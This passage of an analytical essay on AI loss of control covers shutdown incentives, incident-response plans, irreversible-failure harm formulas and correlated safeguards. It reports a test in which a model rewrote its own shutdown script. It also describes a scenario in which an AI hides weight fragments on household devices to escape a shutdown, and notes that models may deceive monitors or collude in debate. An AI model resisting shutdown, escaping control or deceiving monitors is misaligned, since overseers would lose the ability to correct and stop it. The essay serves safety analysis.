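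Rewarding the AI for accepting shutdown doesn't easily solve this. Suppose an AI scores 10 for finishing its task. If it scores less for being shut down, it has a reason to disable the shutdown switch. If it scores more, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If it scores exactly 10, it has no reason to interfere with the switch, but also no reason to keep it working or to build one into any new system it creates. Soares and colleagues found no formula that met all their requirements. Today's language models don't follow an explicit score like this when people use them, so the difficulty may not carry over directly. Training could still give them a tendency to resist shutdown.

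Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model and found that it tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, ChinaTechNews reports. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters, so publishing weights can remove a safeguard against a model resisting shutdown. Tse and colleagues had found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases the risk of losing control, but said they would revise this conclusion if such evidence appeared. One test of one model doesn't settle the question, and rewriting a script is far from escaping human control.

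The main difference between these failures and surgical complications is that an AI can resist correction. Bacteria can evolve resistance to antibiotics, but a surgical complication can't falsify test results or persuade staff to stop treatment. The surgical evidence therefore supports rescue from failures that don't adapt to the rescuers. Resistance could also lower the chance of responding before irreversible harm occurs. With a mean response time of 2 hours and a mean time to irreversible harm of 10 hours, the chance of rescue was 83%. If the AI hid the failure well enough to raise the mean response time to 50 hours, the chance would fall to 17%.

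### Regaining control

Loss of control can be partial. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose it at one level and keep it at a higher one. If the software that runs a city's traffic lights stops responding to its operators, for example, the city has lost control of the lights, but the police can still direct traffic by hand. Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without an AI gaining it, because enough disruption could cause the loss. Their definition covers events far milder than a takeover, so it supports the claim that some losses of control are recoverable but doesn't show that the worst ones are.

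Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, concentrates on the worst loss-of-control incidents, using the narrower definition under which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. People need a response plan for the extremely costly cases, but no plan can help once regaining control is impossible, so they have to make sure beforehand that such a situation can't arise.

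Gruetzemacher divides the costly cases into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental case, trading agents might react to one another faster than people can follow. Disconnecting them stops the problem, so he recommends circuit breakers, automatic switches like those that halt a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. In an adversarial case, an AI deliberately works against the people trying to stop it. For these cases he recommends escalation, in which the authorities take increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone.

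| Severity | Adversarial case | Accidental case |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: action at one data centre at most | Isolate the system and monitor it more closely | Automatic kill switches and human checkpoints |
| Class 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Shut down networks and deny the AI computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shut down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

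Containment alone doesn't end an adversarial case. In one of Gruetzemacher's scenarios, an AI hides pieces of its weights on thousands of household devices, along with a program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the authorities are relaxing the shutdown, the program reassembles the AI, which now has information about how people respond. Gruetzemacher therefore adds a step between containment and recovery, called threat neutralisation, in which people eliminate the AI before restoring the infrastructure. Nobody has shown how to do this reliably. Replacing all the affected computers and networks would come closest, but he thinks governments are unlikely to pay for that.

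His main proposal is to make recovery possible, even if at enormous loss, in cases where it would otherwise be impossible. People would list the ways an AI could make recovery impossible, then remove them one at a time. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic code from equipment under human control, with the check built into the hardware. Power stations could have physical off-switches that no one can override through a network, and restarting them could require two people on site. The defenders would rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence can't get around, so they wouldn't have to outthink it.

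The proposal is attractive because people can begin work on such switches without first solving alignment or agreeing to slow AI down. But it assumes that systems that are secure today would stay secure against a superintelligence. People are also a weak point, since an AI could persuade the two at the power station. Gruetzemacher acknowledges this and suggests tighter rules on equipment for making pathogens, so that an AI that persuaded someone would have fewer ways to use their help.

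He leaves out detection and verification, and thinks the response should still work if both are poor. Experience with ordinary incidents makes this doubtful. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, and an AI trying to hide could use a similar delay to spread. A catastrophic loss of control might be easier to notice than one stolen set of statistics, but by then it might be too late for anything short of Class 2.

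A severe response also does enormous damage. If a shutdown would do a tenth as much harm as the catastrophe and would certainly prevent it, then on expected harm alone it is worth ordering only when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 10%. If stocks of food, medicine and backup power cut the shutdown's harm to a hundredth of the catastrophe's, the threshold falls to 1%. Gruetzemacher argues for such preparations partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown they expect to be survivable. That willingness would also make unnecessary shutdowns more likely, so better verification would be valuable too.

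### Irreversible failures in the harm formula

The harm formula used so far allows every failure a loss of at most L. To include much worse failures, let s be the share of failures that are irreversible and M the loss from each of them. Rescue then affects only the others, and expected harm per task is

H = p[(1 − s)(qL + (1 − q)c) + sM]

Suppose that 0.1% of failures are irreversible and each causes a loss of 1,000,000. The other values are the same as in the file-deletion example, with p at 2%, q at 20%, L at 100 and c at 5. Ordinary failures then contribute about 24 to the average harm of a failure, and irreversible ones contribute 1,000.

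| Change | Expected harm per task | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.48 | – |
| Halve failure to rescue, q | 20.29 | 0.9% |
| Rescue every ordinary failure | 20.10 | 1.9% |
| Halve the error rate, p | 10.24 | 50% |
| Halve the irreversible share, s | 10.48 | 49% |
| Make half of the irreversible failures recoverable at a cost of 100,000 | 11.48 | 44% |

Even perfect rescue from ordinary failures removes less than 2% of the harm. The last row, which corresponds to Gruetzemacher's proposal, shows the effect of making recovery possible after failures that would otherwise be permanent. With recovery, each of these failures would still be a thousand times as harmful as losing a file, but making recovery possible removes almost as much harm as preventing them.

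Halving the error rate halves expected harm only if it also halves the number of irreversible failures. Suppose clearer instructions eliminate half of all failures, but no irreversible ones. Then the failure rate p falls to 1%, the irreversible share s rises to 0.2%, and expected harm falls by just 1.2%, to 20.24. A developer that reports a much lower error rate may therefore have done little about the failures that matter most. The useful figure is p × s, the rate of irreversible failures per task.

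The result also depends on the share of failures that are irreversible, which nobody knows. If one failure in a million is irreversible instead of one in a thousand, halving q cuts expected harm by 38% and halving s cuts it by only 2%. The two are equally effective when about one failure in 53,000 is irreversible. Developers can't easily learn from ordinary experience whether an AI system is above or below that rate, because tens of thousands of failures could pass without an irreversible one. They can instead look at what the system can do. An agent that can edit files only in a backed-up folder has few ways to cause an irreversible failure, whereas one that controls laboratory equipment may have many.

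### Safeguards that fail together

If no single safeguard is good enough to prevent a catastrophe, developers can use several. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how much this helps. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail at once in only one in ten billion cases. If they share every blind spot, like copies of one AI checker, a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time would be better than all ten.

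Even a small chance of a shared failure removes most of the benefit of having several safeguards. Suppose there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten safeguards, such as a model skilled at deceiving its developers, and that the safeguards otherwise fail independently. The chance that all ten fail is then about 1%, a hundred million times higher than if they were fully independent. Adding an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

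Dung and Mai assessed which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven ways of making models safe. The three that fit most easily into current training use feedback from people, feedback from another AI, or supervision of a strong model by a weaker supervisor. These three share almost all their weaknesses. A sudden jump in capabilities, early deception by the model, or dangerous generalisation from its safety training could each defeat all three. Methods with different weaknesses tend to cost more or produce less capable models, so companies have less reason to use them.

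Debate and representation engineering, two methods of moderate cost, complement each other. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge, which may expose deception but fails if the AIs collude. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, so collusion doesn't matter, but a model that learned early to deceive might evade it. Together they cover every condition except dangerous generalisation, but early deception and collusion could occur together, and then both would fail. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and their text and summary table are inconsistent about whether one of the other methods is vulnerable to deception.

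They left out monitoring and other controls that work after training, but noted that these are promising additional layers because they are so different. This supports building rescue capacity even where prevention matters most. A physical off-switch still works if the safety training generalised badly. Monitoring is less independent, because a model that can deceive its trainers may also be able to deceive a monitor that reads its written reasoning. For rare catastrophes, a mediocre safeguard that fails for different reasons can be worth more than a good one that shares the weaknesses of existing safeguards.

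### Whether delaying failure makes it worse

A safeguard that only postpones failure could do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne illustrate this in *AI Safety* with a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would climb higher before falling, and the fall could kill her instead of breaking her ankle. AI safety measures could do similar harm if a serious failure is certain, failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and the measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.

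Whether a safety measure that might only postpone failure is worthwhile depends on how certain the later failure is. Suppose failure would cause a loss of 100 now, or 10,000 if the measure postponed it. The measure is worthwhile only if it has a better than 99% chance of preventing the later failure. If postponement doubled the loss, the chance would only have to exceed 50%. Cappelen and colleagues defend the assumption of certain failure by arguing that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, while the damage an AI could do keeps growing. But fallible safeguards make failure possible in any given year, and it becomes certain only if developers keep building more powerful systems indefinitely.

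One objection is that people learn from failures, and learn more from serious ones than mild ones. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if using chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. This underrates what people can change after a survivable failure. Developers can retrain their models and governments can install off-switches, which may make the next climb safer. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same fallible people and organisations would limit how fast anyone could apply the lessons.

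The obvious remedy is a safety net, which corresponds to rescue. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary rescue measures, but they doubt that any would suffice against the worst failures, because undoing damage takes much more precision than causing it. They add that rescue measures could spread out the timing of failures. Suppose the damage from a failure doubles every year, starting from 1 in year 0. A failure in year 5 does 32 units of damage. If it is instead equally likely to come in year 3 or year 7, the average damage is 68, although the average date is the same. They concede that the argument stops applying once a failure would be fatal anyway. If damage has a limit, delaying a failure that would already reach it doesn't make it worse, and the people affected gain the extra years.

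The argument also doesn't count against every kind of prevention. It applies to safety measures that lead developers to build or deploy more powerful models, but not to refusing to train or release such models, which limits how much harm a failure could do. Monitoring can work either way. A developer that stops when its monitor finds a fault also limits the potential harm. If it instead uses the monitor to justify giving its agents more power, it needs good reason to think the monitor will still work once they have that power.
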